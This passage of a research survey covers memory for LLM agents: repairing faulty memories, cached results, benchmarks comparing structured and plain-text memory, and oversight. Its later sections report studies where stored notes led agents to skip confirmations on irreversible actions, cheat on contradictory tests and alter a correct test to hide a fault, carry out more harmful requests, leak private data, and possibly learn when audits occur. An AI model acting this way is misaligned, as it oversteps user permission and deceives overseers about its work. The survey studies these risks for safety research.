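By the time somebody corrects r1, the assistant may have booked a hotel in Leeds, told Dana about it and saved a memory of the booking. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the cascade to such steps. Its method starts from memories that a person or a diagnostic tool has already identified as faulty, and follows logged links to the claims, plans, tool calls, answers and later memories that relied on them. It deletes the faulty memories, keeps any step that also rests on an unaffected source, and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs.

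One of their cases shows why deletion alone may not be enough. An agent comparing prices for a product recommended StoreB at $66.95 because a false memory gave StoreC's price as $88.67. Deleting the false price would leave the agent without a price for StoreC. The method reran the price comparison, found the product at StoreC for $63.99 and changed the recommendation. All six alternatives the researchers tried failed on this case.

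With GPT-4o, the method answered correctly in 85.3% of 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, compared with 77.3% when a language model planned the repair. It used 5.7 model calls per case instead of 9.8, and it kept all the sound memories. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the two approaches scored about the same, at 73.3% and 74.0%.

The repairs often didn't last. Wang and colleagues loaded each repaired store into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. The answer was wrong again in 26.6% of the cases the method had fixed, compared with 12.1% for repairs planned by a language model. For stale memories the figure was 78.1%. One likely reason is that the store lacked the newer fact, so deleting the old one left nothing in its place. For example, if the assistant deletes r1 and answers one request correctly from Dana's message about Bristol, it will have the same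 trouble next month unless it also stores the information about Bristol. Rerunning almost every step cut the recurrence rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case.

These tests also provide little evidence about cleaning up derived memories. The method considered 143 of them, classified 141 as independently supported, and set none aside. Its standard is lenient because one unaffected source is enough, even if that source supports only part of the memory. Under this rule, r3 would survive the correction of r1 as long as nobody had questioned r2.

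Changing a memory store can't reverse what happened outside it. If Dana's booking has a cancellable rate, the assistant can cancel it, which programmers call a compensating action. If she has already paid for a night in the wrong city, there may be nothing to cancel. *MemTX* (2026), another system for withdrawing memories and their consequences, compensates for reversible actions and logs the others as effects that have escaped. It uses a fixed label for each tool to determine whether the tool's actions are reversible, and that label can be wrong for a particular action, such as a refund that has already gone through. Like MemoRepair, it can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded.

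### Cached computation

A correction can also miss a copy of the old memory that isn't stored as text. A model computes intermediate results for each token it reads, and the software that runs the model can cache these results so that the assistant responds sooner when it reads the same notes about Dana again. But results computed from "Dana's office is in Leeds" still encode the old fact after somebody corrects the sentence.

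*PLACEMEM* (Ganguly, 2026) describes a prototype that gives a memory's text and its cached results a single identity, with links to anything derived from them. Correcting the text then invalidates the cached results and dependent summaries. In a test of 48 requests, a system without this rule reused outdated cached results 17 times after corrections, while a system with it never did and processed each correction in about a millisecond. The test used a stand-in for the language model, so its response times don't show how much computing the cache would save with a real model.

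Ganguly also ran a small test with a real but very small model (230 million parameters), asking it 27 questions after corrections under each condition. The model gave the outdated answer every time without invalidation and the corrected answer every time with it. The first word of the reply came after about 21 milliseconds in both cases, compared with 36 when the system sent the corrected text and reused nothing. Each question asked only for an identifier that appeared in the supplied summary, so the test checked whether PLACEMEM selected the current version of a memory, not whether it could find every conclusion that the old version had influenced.

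## Does structured memory work better than plain text?

The repairs described so far need memory stored as linked units, and creating the links takes work. A developer who only wants good answers may prefer to keep plain text. Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly by counting how many questions an agent answers correctly.

### What each side predicts

Structured memory should help with counting. Suppose Dana asks in December how many hotel stays she has had this year. If each booking is in a separate passage and the assistant retrieves only the ten closest passages, it will miscount once she has more than ten bookings. A running list would include them all. Structure should also help with facts that change, since an end date distinguishes her old office from her new one, and with relations, since the answer to "Who is my manager's manager?" may depend on two messages with few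 words in common. Luo and colleagues argue more generally that explicit structure avoids the ambiguity of similarity search.

Plain text keeps the words around a statement, which extraction can lose. Saving it also takes little compute, because a program can store a message without calling a model. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) adds that today's models are trained heavily on file tools, so they may be better at searching a file than at using an unfamiliar knowledge graph. Letta sells an agent platform, and its research team built MemGPT.

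Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* that unstructured storage loses the relations needed to answer multi-hop and time-related questions, but that using a language model to sort every memory is expensive.

### StructMemEval

The strongest evidence for organising memory comes from StructMemEval, a test by Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*. They chose tasks that a person would solve by keeping organised notes. Each scenario is a series of messages followed by questions, and the main set contains the 51 longest of 207 scenarios:

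- **Ledgers (15):** friends pay for shared expenses, and the agent works out who owes whom once debts cancel out.
- **Trees (10):** messages give family or workplace relations one at a time, and the agent has to find how two people are connected.
- **Changing states (14):** a user moves between cities, for example, so "my neighbour" refers to different people at different times.
- **Preferences (12):** a user comments on films, books and music, and the agent answers questions such as which genre the user likes more.

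The table gives the percentage of correct answers, judged by GPT-4o. Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the total weights the four groups equally.

| System | Changing states | Trees | Ledgers | Preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem-agent | 84 | 98 | 16 | 37 | 59 |
| Mem0 | 29 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| EMem-G | 36 | 55 | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| EMem | 29 | 57 | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Mem0, graph version | 0 | 72 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
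| Plain retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

Mem-agent keeps its own notes in Markdown, a plain-text format with headings and links. The researchers cleared its conversation after every message, so it had to answer from the notes. Plain retrieval stores the messages unchanged and gives the model the ten closest to the question. EMem extracts short statements about events, and EMem-G adds a graph for searching them.

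Plain retrieval was bound to do poorly on these tasks. In the tree tasks, the two people are ten links apart, and the messages about the middle of the chain name neither of them. A ledger with 50 transactions doesn't fit in ten messages. Mem-agent can instead update a family tree or a table of payments as messages arrive.

Mem-agent stores memory in files that are closer to ordinary text than Mem0's separate facts or its graph, yet it scored about twice as high as Mem0. This result supports organising memory, but not any particular kind of database. Shutova and colleagues warn against ranking memory systems by these scores, because they ran each one with its default settings.

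The main results also leave out a model that reads the whole conversation, which is an obvious plain-text comparison. The paper describes the main scenarios as having at least 250 messages, but by its own counts, the conversations with the most changes of state average only about 52 messages. Current models could easily read that much. Shutova and colleagues mention that a model with the full text still sometimes invented transactions, but they don't report a score for it.

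The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of memory system. With Mem-agent's notes, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50%, GPT-5.5 35% and Claude Opus 4.7 27%. The model can even change how the systems rank. On the 14 scenarios with four or five state changes, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 6 correctly with Mem-agent and 7 with Mem0. The large gap between Mem-agent and Mem0 in the table may depend on how well Gemini 3.1 Pro manages files.

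### Choosing a structure and keeping it accurate

An agent can fail these tasks because it chose a poor structure for its notes, or because it chose a good one and made mistakes in it. To distinguish these causes, Shutova and colleagues wrote hints for the model on how to organise its memory. They attribute a failure to the choice of structure if the hint fixes it, and to maintaining or using the structure if the agent still fails.

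One of their examples shows how much the organization of memory can matter. A user lives in Ubud, in Bali, and the agent keeps one file for the user and one for each acquaintance. The files for Franz and Elif both contain the word "neighbour". When the user moves to Montreal, where Marie lives, the agent changes the city only in the user's file. When asked who the user's neighbours are now, it wrongly names Franz and Elif as well as Marie. With the hint, the agent lists neighbours by city in the user's own file, so the move requires only one edit.

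"Franz is a neighbour" depended on the user's address, just as Dana's hotel preference (r3) depends on her office. The hinted notes don't need a cascade, because they never store the conclusion separately from the city it depends on. This won't work for every memory. For example, a three-step booking procedure stored under "Leeds" won't become correct for Bristol.

Hints helped with both memory systems and with two older models. These are the percentages of all 42 state-tracking scenarios that each answered correctly:

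| Model | Mem-agent | With hint | Mem0 | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 74 | 29 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 79 | 62 | 81 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the hint raised the score by 15 to 19 points, while the choice between the two systems changed it by 2. Models that can write a tree or a ledger in a programming task don't always identify when one would be useful in a conversation.

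However, the hints do more than choose a structure. The published hint for trees tells the agent to give each person a file and to record each relation in both people's files in one step. It also tells the agent to answer questions by following one link at a time and keeping a list of the people already visited. Some of the improvement on trees may come from this search method. The hint's author also knows what the questions will be about, whereas Dana's assistant doesn't know in March that she will ask for a total in December.

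Ledgers are mainly a problem of maintenance. The next table shows how many of 15 ledgers Gemini 3 Pro settled correctly at each length. (The counts come from the paper's separate results for each level of distraction, which don't match the averages it prints for the hinted version.)

| Transactions | Retrieval of 20 messages | Mem-agent | Mem-agent with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
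| 20 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Retrieval settled every ledger with 10 transactions and most of those with 20, but none with 50, because 20 retrieved messages can't cover that many transactions. The agent's notes did worse on the shorter ledgers, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the ledgers grew. The hint made little difference, because the agent usually understood that it needed a table of payments but made mistakes in the entries. It once recorded the same €18 round twice, as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub". Another time it merged two museum visits that cost €45 and €48. It also recorded that Alice had bought Bob a sandwich for €15, though no message mentions a sandwich.

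Even rare errors of this kind can leave most long ledgers wrong. If each entry independently had a 96.4% chance of being right, all 50 would be right 16% of the time (0.964⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16), which matches Mem-agent's score in the main test. A more elaborate structure would not reduce this error rate by itself. Source links might, because a program could reject an entry that cites no message and flag two entries that cite the same one. Shutova and colleagues didn't test whether source links reduce these errors.

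### Simple methods on LoCoMo and LongMemEval

StructMemEval exists partly because simple methods do so well on the two most common tests of conversational memory. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Zhou and Han, 2025) presents EMem, a simple system designed as a baseline for comparison. For each session of a conversation, a model writes self-contained statements, such as one saying that Bob spent five days in Tokyo in March 2024 to attend a named conference. A typical knowledge graph would split this statement into five relations and have to rejoin them later. EMem stores each statement whole, with its date and the turns it came from. To answer a question, it finds the 30 most similar statements, and a model discards the irrelevant ones.

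| Method | LoCoMo, GPT-4o mini | LoCoMo, GPT-4.1 mini | LongMemEval, GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens per LoCoMo question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMem-G | 78.0 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 988 |
| EMem | 78.0 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 738 |
| Nemori | 74.4 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 2,745 |
| Full conversation | 72.3 | 80.6 | 65.6 | 23,653 |
| Mem0 | 61.3 | 66.3 | – | – |
| Zep | 58.5 | 61.6 | – | – |

On LoCoMo, giving the model the full conversation worked better than using Mem0 or Zep. EMem beat the full conversation with about 3% as many tokens. On LongMemEval, where conversations are over four times as long, EMem led the full conversation by 17 points. So selecting the right text can help a model more than showing it everything, at least with these older, smaller models.

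The LongMemEval comparison is slightly uneven because Zhou and Han tested EMem on 470 of the 500 questions, leaving out trick questions, while the score for the full conversation matches a count over all 500. Even if EMem had failed all 30 missing questions, it would have scored 78% and still been ahead.

EMem is simple, but its memory is still structured, because each statement can be addressed individually and links to its source. EMem-G adds a graph that connects statements mentioning the same people and things, so a search can move from one to another. The graph raised scores by at most two points. Removing the step in which a model discards irrelevant statements lowered EMem's LoCoMo score by 3.2 points with GPT-4o mini.

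EMem's extraction loses some information. EMem was designed to record events, and with GPT-4.1 mini it scored 46.7% on 30 questions about a user's preferences. Nemori, which writes longer accounts of each episode and then identifies the user's habits, scored 86.7%.

Letta tested a setup closer to plain text. It put each LoCoMo conversation in a file and gave an agent running on GPT-4o mini tools to search the file by meaning or by exact words. The agent could keep rephrasing its query and searching again before answering. It scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its graph version. However, the agent had more than a bare text file, because Letta's software had automatically indexed the file by meaning. The repeated searching may also explain the result better than the use of a file does.

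A more controlled comparison in *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) also favoured the original text. The paper compared a graph with nine types of node, such as person, event and preference, with a search over unedited conversation turns. Both methods used the same answering model and started from the five best matches. On LongMemEval, the model answered 45.4% of questions correctly with the graph and 53.6% with the unedited turns.

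The graph fell furthest behind on questions about something the assistant had said earlier, scoring 60.7% compared with 91.1%, probably because splitting a recommendation into entities loses its wording. It also did worse on facts that had changed (51.3% compared with 59.0%), where structure should have helped. It did better only on questions about time, where it got 2 more right out of 133. Rusu and colleagues used one small model to extract the graph, so a better extractor might narrow the gap. Verbatim passages also beat extracted records in *Fidelity Before Structure*.

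### Problems with the benchmarks

Many of these scores come from companies that sell memory systems. Chhikara and colleagues, who work on Mem0, found that Mem0 outperformed existing memory systems. Letta then published a better score for its own product and questioned how Mem0 had tested MemGPT. Emergence AI reports in *Emergence is The New New State of the Art in Agent Memory* that its simple retrieval method scores 82.4% on LongMemEval, the same as GPT-4o given only the sessions that contain the answer. Emergence AI has less reason than most to exaggerate this result, since it also sells a more elaborate method and expects structured memory to be vital.

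Scores for the same system vary widely between papers. Logica Mind, an open-source memory project, lists Zep at 66% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, a figure from the Mem0 paper. Zhou and Han list it at 58.5% with the same model, a figure from the Nemori paper. The two sources differ even more on plain retrieval, at 61% and 30.2%. Zhou and Han's version used passages of 4,096 tokens, which is a poor choice for conversations with many unrelated details. A badly set up plain retrieval baseline can be enough to make a new system look impressive.

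The tests are also small by current standards. A LoCoMo conversation averages about 24,000 tokens and a LongMemEval history about 105,000, so both fit easily in a context window of a million tokens. Letta points out that LoCoMo mainly tests whether a system can find a passage. It is a weak test of whether an agent keeps its memory organized.

Another weakness of LongMemEval is that each question comes with its own separate history. When Rusu and colleagues put all 500 histories in one graph, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 30.0%. Some of that drop is artificial, because the histories describe different users and can contradict each other. But a real assistant's store keeps growing, and LongMemEval can't measure how that growth affects accuracy.

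Mem0 makes two good criticisms of memory tests. Some let a system add 50,000 tokens of memory to every prompt, which few businesses would pay for. Tests of retrieval alone don't show whether a system replaces stale memories, though Mem0's current design doesn't replace them. Deng and colleagues found another source of error, wrong answer keys, when they labelled failures for MemTrace.

### Does it help to arrange files in folders?

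*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) compared folders that an agent had organised with unedited records and with retrieved passages, on long conversations and simulated physical tasks. When there was a lot of material, organised folders cut the work of searching by about half. None of the agents gave better answers because of them, though, even if mem-agent's success might suggest that well-organised files would help. As the folders grew, all but the strongest of the agents managing them let them become disorganised.

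A second experiment changed only where the files were stored. *Librarian Agents* (2026) took 49 collections that an agent had organised and asked 435 questions about each of three versions. One version kept the original folders, one put every file in a single folder, and one moved files into folders where they didn't belong.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens spent navigating |
|---|---|---|
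| Original folders | 55.9% | 3,635 |
| One folder | 57.7% | 5,497 |
| Shuffled | 51.7% | 3,612 |

Without folders, the agent used 51% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. With misleading folders, it used no more tokens than usual but got fewer answers right, presumably because it looked in the wrong place and stopped. Accuracy fell by about four points, which is only modestly larger than the standard errors of the individual scores (2.6 and 2.9 points).

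*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) seems to find the reverse, that folders make searching slower. Agents needed 3 to 6 search steps when all the files were in one folder with readable names, and 7 to 16 when the files were in nested folders with random codes for names. The names probably explain some of the difference. An agent can guess what is in `dana-office.md`, but has to open a file named with a random code to find out what it contains. Identifiers are useful for tracing and editing a memory, but agents have to search more when random codes are the only labels.

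### Designs between the extremes

Several designs from 2026 keep the original text and add a layer that is easier to search. HORMA, the system in *Organize then Retrieve* (2026), arranges notes in folders, and each note has a short summary, dates and references to the raw runs it came from. To improve its organising instructions, HORMA compares tasks the agent solved only with the raw history and tasks it solved only with the notes. The first group shows where the notes left out something important, and the second shows where they removed distracting text.

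NapMem, described in *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026), has three levels of memory: raw evidence, compact records and broader summaries. The agent moves between them and stops when it has enough evidence. TierMem, described in *From Lossy to Verified*, works on the same principle.

A system can also choose the structure to suit the conversation. FluxMem, the system in *Choosing How to Remember*, groups messages into episodes and stores each one in chronological order, as a graph of entities, or as a hierarchy of topics. A small classifier chooses among the three using 12 features, including signs of dates, relations between entities, and topics. To train it, the researchers ran the agent on a separate set of conversations with all three structures. They scored the quality of the replies and the use of memory, then labelled each conversation with the structure that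 scored best.

Using GPT-4.1, FluxMem answered 72.4% of questions correctly on PersonaMem, a test of how well an assistant tracks a user's preferences. The next best system scored 63.3%. On LoCoMo, FluxMem's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, was 51.2, compared with 46.4 for the next best system.

It is less clear whether choosing a structure caused these gains. Removing the graph lowered the F1 score on multi-hop questions from 48.6 to 42.0, as one would expect, but removing other parts lowered it about as much. The score fell to 42.4 without the hierarchy and to 41.2 without an unrelated component that decides when to merge new messages into an old episode. None of these tests used one structure throughout or chose a structure at random, so they don't show how much the classifier's choices contribute.

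### What structure costs

The clearest saving from any kind of selective memory is in the text a model reads for each question. Memori Labs, another vendor, reports these averages for LoCoMo:

| Method | Tokens added per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Memori | 1,294 | $0.0010 |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | $0.0014 |
| Zep | 3,911 | $0.0031 |
| Full conversation | 26,031 | $0.0208 |

These figures leave out the tokens used to write the memory. Mem0 saves about 24,300 tokens per question compared with the full conversation. If writing the memory uses as many tokens as reading the conversation ten times, since each extraction also includes earlier messages and a summary, Mem0 would need about 11 questions to make up for them. An assistant that Dana uses every week would reach that number quickly, but for one question about one document, writing structured memory would use more tokens than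 it saved. Providers also often charge less for text that a model has recently read, so breaking even on price would take more questions.

Each additional layer of structure takes more model calls to write. According to Zhou and Han, EMem calls a model once per session, or about 27 times for a LoCoMo conversation. EMem-G then calls a model again for each of about 570 statements to identify the people and things in it. With GPT-4.1 mini, those extra calls raised accuracy by 1.1 points. *LycheeMemory V2* reduces the number of calls by waiting until a stretch of conversation on one topic is complete, instead of calling a model after every exchange.

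Systems that don't use a model to write memory can be competitive. Logica Mind reports 67.3% on LoCoMo for a version of its own software that never calls a model when writing. In the same table, Mem0, which calls a model at every write, scores 66.9%.

The systems also use different amounts of storage, though storage is inexpensive. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* reports that, on a later version of PersonaMem, NapMem used 0.69 GiB, Mem0 1.40 GiB and Zep 3.50 GiB. AgeMem, an unlinked store, used 0.34 GiB, but its answers were much worse than NapMem's.

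Few of these comparisons measure delay. TierMem took less than half as long per question as it did when it always read the original pages, so summaries can save time when they are good enough. Searching through files adds delay because every step needs another call to the model. Agents also repeat much of this work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* found that 42% of the folder listings agents requested repeated one from an earlier session.

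### Which property did each test vary?

Most of the comparisons above changed several things at once, so they can't show the separate effects of identifiers, types, source links and forward links.

| Comparison | Which of the four differed | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mem-agent and Mem0 | Identifiers, which belong to files in one and to single facts in the other | How the agent updates and searches its memory |
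| Mem-agent with and without hints | Sometimes identifiers, if the hint gives each person a file | The arrangement of facts, and sometimes instructions for answering |
| EMem and the full conversation | Identifiers and source links | The wording and amount of text |
| EMem and EMem-G | None | A graph used for searching |
| Letta's file and Mem0 | Identifiers | Original wording, repeated searches |
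| Rusu and colleagues' graph and unedited turns | Identifiers for single facts, and types | Original wording |
| Folders, one folder and shuffled folders | None | Where the files are |
| FluxMem with and without one structure | None | How an episode is organised |

Forward links don't appear in the table. The tests that varied them, such as Tether's, measured whether an agent acted on conclusions that were no longer valid, an error that questions about a conversation rarely reveal. The closest thing to a test of source links is Lee and colleagues' comparison of WikiTrace with and without access to past runs, although the agents' instructions also differed.

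None of these tests asked a person to find or correct a wrong memory, so a high score doesn't show that doing so would be easy. Letta's file contains the full conversation, but Dana couldn't correct what it says about her office without altering the record of what she said or adding a note that a search might miss. Mem-agent's ledger is a neat table that anyone can edit. A careful reader might notice that "drinks" and "beers at the pub" are the same €18 expense, but would have to reread all the messages to discover that the sandwich purchase it lists never happened.

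## What does inspectable memory add to the oversight of agents?

Structured memory could be worth having even if it answered questions no better than plain text, because somebody has to notice when an agent starts to behave badly and be able to correct it. The case for inspectable memory as a tool of oversight has three premises:

1. Agents that learn while in use can change after their developers have tested them.
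2. Much of that change is in the memory store.
3. If people can read and edit the store, they can notice a harmful change and reverse it.

For today's agents, the evidence for the first two premises is good. The evidence for the third is much thinner.

### How learning changes an agent

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that an agent's goals can stay the same while a new belief changes how it pursues them. A child who finds out where meat comes from may become a vegetarian. An agent trained to be honest with people and avoid harming them might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it stores that conclusion, later sessions start from it. Herd offered this as a prediction and suggested testing it with memory systems that already existed.

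Tests before release become less informative once an agent accumulates memories, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026). Developers can run a new model through thousands of scenarios, but an agent with months of memories is no longer the system they tested. They could test it with invented memories, though it is hard to imitate months of decisions in which earlier ones shaped later ones. They could also retest the agent regularly during use, but this costs more. The essay expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be enough if the agent learns through readable text and can't drift far from the tested version.

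The change can start with a harmless exchange. Suppose Dana asks the travel assistant to swap a twin room for a double at the same price. When it asks her to confirm, she replies, "Go ahead, no need to check with me," and it stores the note "Dana does not want to be asked for confirmation." Months later she asks it to arrange her team's trip, and it pays for twelve non-refundable rooms without asking.

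### Unsafe actions after ordinary requests

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in much the same situation. An agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user told it to stop asking, and it wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave the note to the same model in a fresh session, with a simulated high-stakes task in which a careful look would reveal a reason to ask first. In one task, the agent had to apply the settings for a $1.2 million payment run that was going to an unverified account. Its instructions were to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

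The table shows how often each model acted without asking in 100 everyday scenarios, such as cancelling a care visit.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Fable 5, the strongest model, was barely affected, so the problem may shrink as models improve. In a less reassuring experiment, Liang and colleagues had agents first repair ten outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do, and then work on a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With its notes from the repairs, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs, up from 29% without memory. The rate rose by only 4 points for the older Sonnet 4.6 and by 1 point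 for Fable 5. The researchers designed the high-stakes scenarios to provoke unsafe actions, so these rates don't show how often such actions happen in ordinary use.

Stored preferences can also affect decisions they have nothing to do with. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of traits such as impatience or concern about cost, then checked the settings the agents chose when they called tools. The settings got worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the scenarios to bring out the effect. A travel assistant with a memory of concern about cost might choose the cheapest insurance for a trip that needs better cover.

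The best evidence that the change is in the store comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents build up lessons from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. With seven models and three sets of requests, the agents carried out more of the harmful requests after gaining experience in all 21 comparisons. The models' weights stayed the same throughout. To rule out the effect of longer input, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of equal length:

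| Model | Harmful web requests carried out, no lessons | With lessons | With padding of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute this risk to lessons that describe how to complete a task but rarely when to refuse one. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) studies the same risk in stored skills, including some written by experts. In some runs, the agent took a prohibited action even though it failed to complete the harmful task.

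### Does the risk grow as memories accumulate?

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) tested an email agent on a mailbox from Enron. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. Counting errors over time therefore isn't enough to show whether memory caused them.

They therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only how much history the agent had stored. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the same model answered safely without it and the unsafe content could be matched to a retrieved memory. In simulated medical and university offices, the rate of these violations usually rose as the stored history grew. It reached about 30% to 50% with memory designs that search the whole history by meaning, but stayed at around 10% to 20% with one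 that favours recent messages. The questions were hard, chosen because at least one design had failed them in a pilot. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates but the same upward trend. The trend remained when the history was shuffled, so the content of the history mattered more than its order.

### DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025) anticipated failures of this kind in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. Episodic memory is memory of particular events that a person or agent took part in. In one of his examples, a household robot sees its owner fetch sugar from a neighbour's flat. It later walks into the flat to get some itself, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission.

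DeChant lists three other risks: an agent could keep a deception going for longer by remembering what it had told people, learn when safety audits tend to happen, or retain things its user wants forgotten. But the same memories could help people monitor an agent when they can't watch it all day, explain what it did, and control what it does next by choosing what it remembers. He adds that people can withhold an agent's own history from it more easily than most information, since the agent can't look that history up on the internet.

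To get the benefits without the risks, he proposes four principles:

1. Users should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The format should let users isolate memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. AI agents should not be able to edit their memories.

An agent that writes notes in ordinary language seems to satisfy the first principle, but DeChant also wants the interpretation to be accurate. A clear note can still be wrong, like the memory of the woman who was supposedly already building a sports academy. DeChant also wants users to be able to ask whether the agent has ever done a certain thing, or what was different this time. A store of dated units with source links suits such questions.

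Many products let users delete memories, but copies of a memory and conclusions drawn from it can remain. Adding memories is less common. DeChant suggests giving agents records of bad actions as warnings. Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this, since records of refusing harmful tasks made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless ones.

Text stores satisfy the third principle well. Several of the experiments above test the same agent with and without its memory, which is possible only because the memory, unlike a skill trained into the model's weights, can be removed cleanly.

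The fourth principle rules out most of the systems described so far. DeChant's reason is that an agent whose reward depends on its own account of its work could improve its score by changing the account. Liang and colleagues' results suggest another reason, because notes usually did more harm than transcripts of the same events. In one experiment, agents that had repaired ten outdated software tests were then given a correct test that was failing because of a fault in the code. Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault in 82% of runs with its own notes and 1% of runs with transcripts.

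Banning agents from writing to their own memory would sacrifice performance, since lessons that agents write for themselves can make them much better at their tasks, as they did in WikiTrace. A workable compromise is to let the agent write derived memories but never alter the source records, and to save every change as a new version. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* further proposes that a separate process check each change for consistency before it enters long-term memory, but the proposal is conceptual and comes with no measurements. DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users edit memories and preventing agents from doing so, but giving the agent read-only access can resolve much of it.

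### Readable text may not reveal its effect

A person can read every word of a note without knowing what the agent will do with it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, makes this objection part of a wider theory. An agent has five layers that can change: its original training, its later safety training, its written description of itself, its memory, and any updates to its weights while in use. Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern:

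g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, o is how easily they can observe it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Memory scores 0.61, the self-description 0.02 and weight updates 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs as illustrations, so the scores are judgements rather than measurements.

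In a small experiment accompanying the theory, Tallam changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive and let it build up memories while users repeatedly asked for fast answers with few caveats. He then restored the original description but kept the memories. On a seven-point scale of decisiveness, the agent scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change, and 5.4 with the original description restored, so 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0)).

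This shows that restoring one visible file may not restore the agent's behaviour. It is weak evidence against inspecting memory, because nobody tried editing the memories. The experiment also lacked a control agent that kept its original description while users made the same requests. Such an agent might have become nearly as decisive by remembering what its users wanted. The experiment used one small model and five questions.

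Liang and colleagues' evidence for the objection is stronger. A language model rated how widely each note applied, from 0 for one action on one occasion to 4 for general permission, even for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said, so a reviewer who compared notes with their sources could have caught most of them. However, notes rated 2 or lower still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes rated 4, so a reviewer who let the narrower notes through would have prevented few unsafe actions. Many of these narrower notes were probably still too broad, since the typical instruction was rated 1. Even a transcript, which adds nothing to what the user said, made most of the models less careful.

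The best response is to test how a memory affects the agent's behavior as well as read it. In the payment task, Sonnet 4.6 applied the settings without asking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it. Liang and colleagues recommend judging any remedy by such tests. But a developer still has to think of the right task to test, and someone reading a note about deleted files might not think of payments.

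### Harmless memories that combine badly

Reviewing memories one at a time can also miss harm that comes from several together. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' cases, an office assistant processed two authorised emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving a colleague £25,000. The assistant wrote in its summary that European staff receive £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000.

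Source links help here because a reviewer can trace the summary to two emails about other people. They help less when the problem is a missing memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes agents that remember only the successes of a risky activity, such as gains from investing borrowed money, and then give overly optimistic advice. Each memory may be true, but none links to the losses, because nobody recorded them.

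When Zhao and colleagues let an agent retrieve more lessons at once, it behaved less safely, even though each lesson was harmless on its own. So it makes sense to check the whole set of memories the agent retrieves for a task, as well as each entry in the store.

### Do source labels limit harm from untrusted content?

Agents also store what they read in emails, web pages and tool results, some of which may be false, sometimes deliberately. Provenance labels can record which memories came from these sources. How much the labels help depends on whether the model has to interpret them or software enforces them.

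Source labels often have little effect on models. In a pilot with one small model, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) added five contradictory summaries to input that carried source labels, and correct answers fell from 45 of 64 to 32. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents responded to how confident a memory sounded. In a budget-approval test, they overspent 38% of the time whether a figure had no source, a named source or a forged one. An explicit "unverified" tag worked better, reducing how often one model wrongly granted access from 72% to 52%. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) likewise found that small models relied more on a stale note without its label, while an official-sounding source made little difference.

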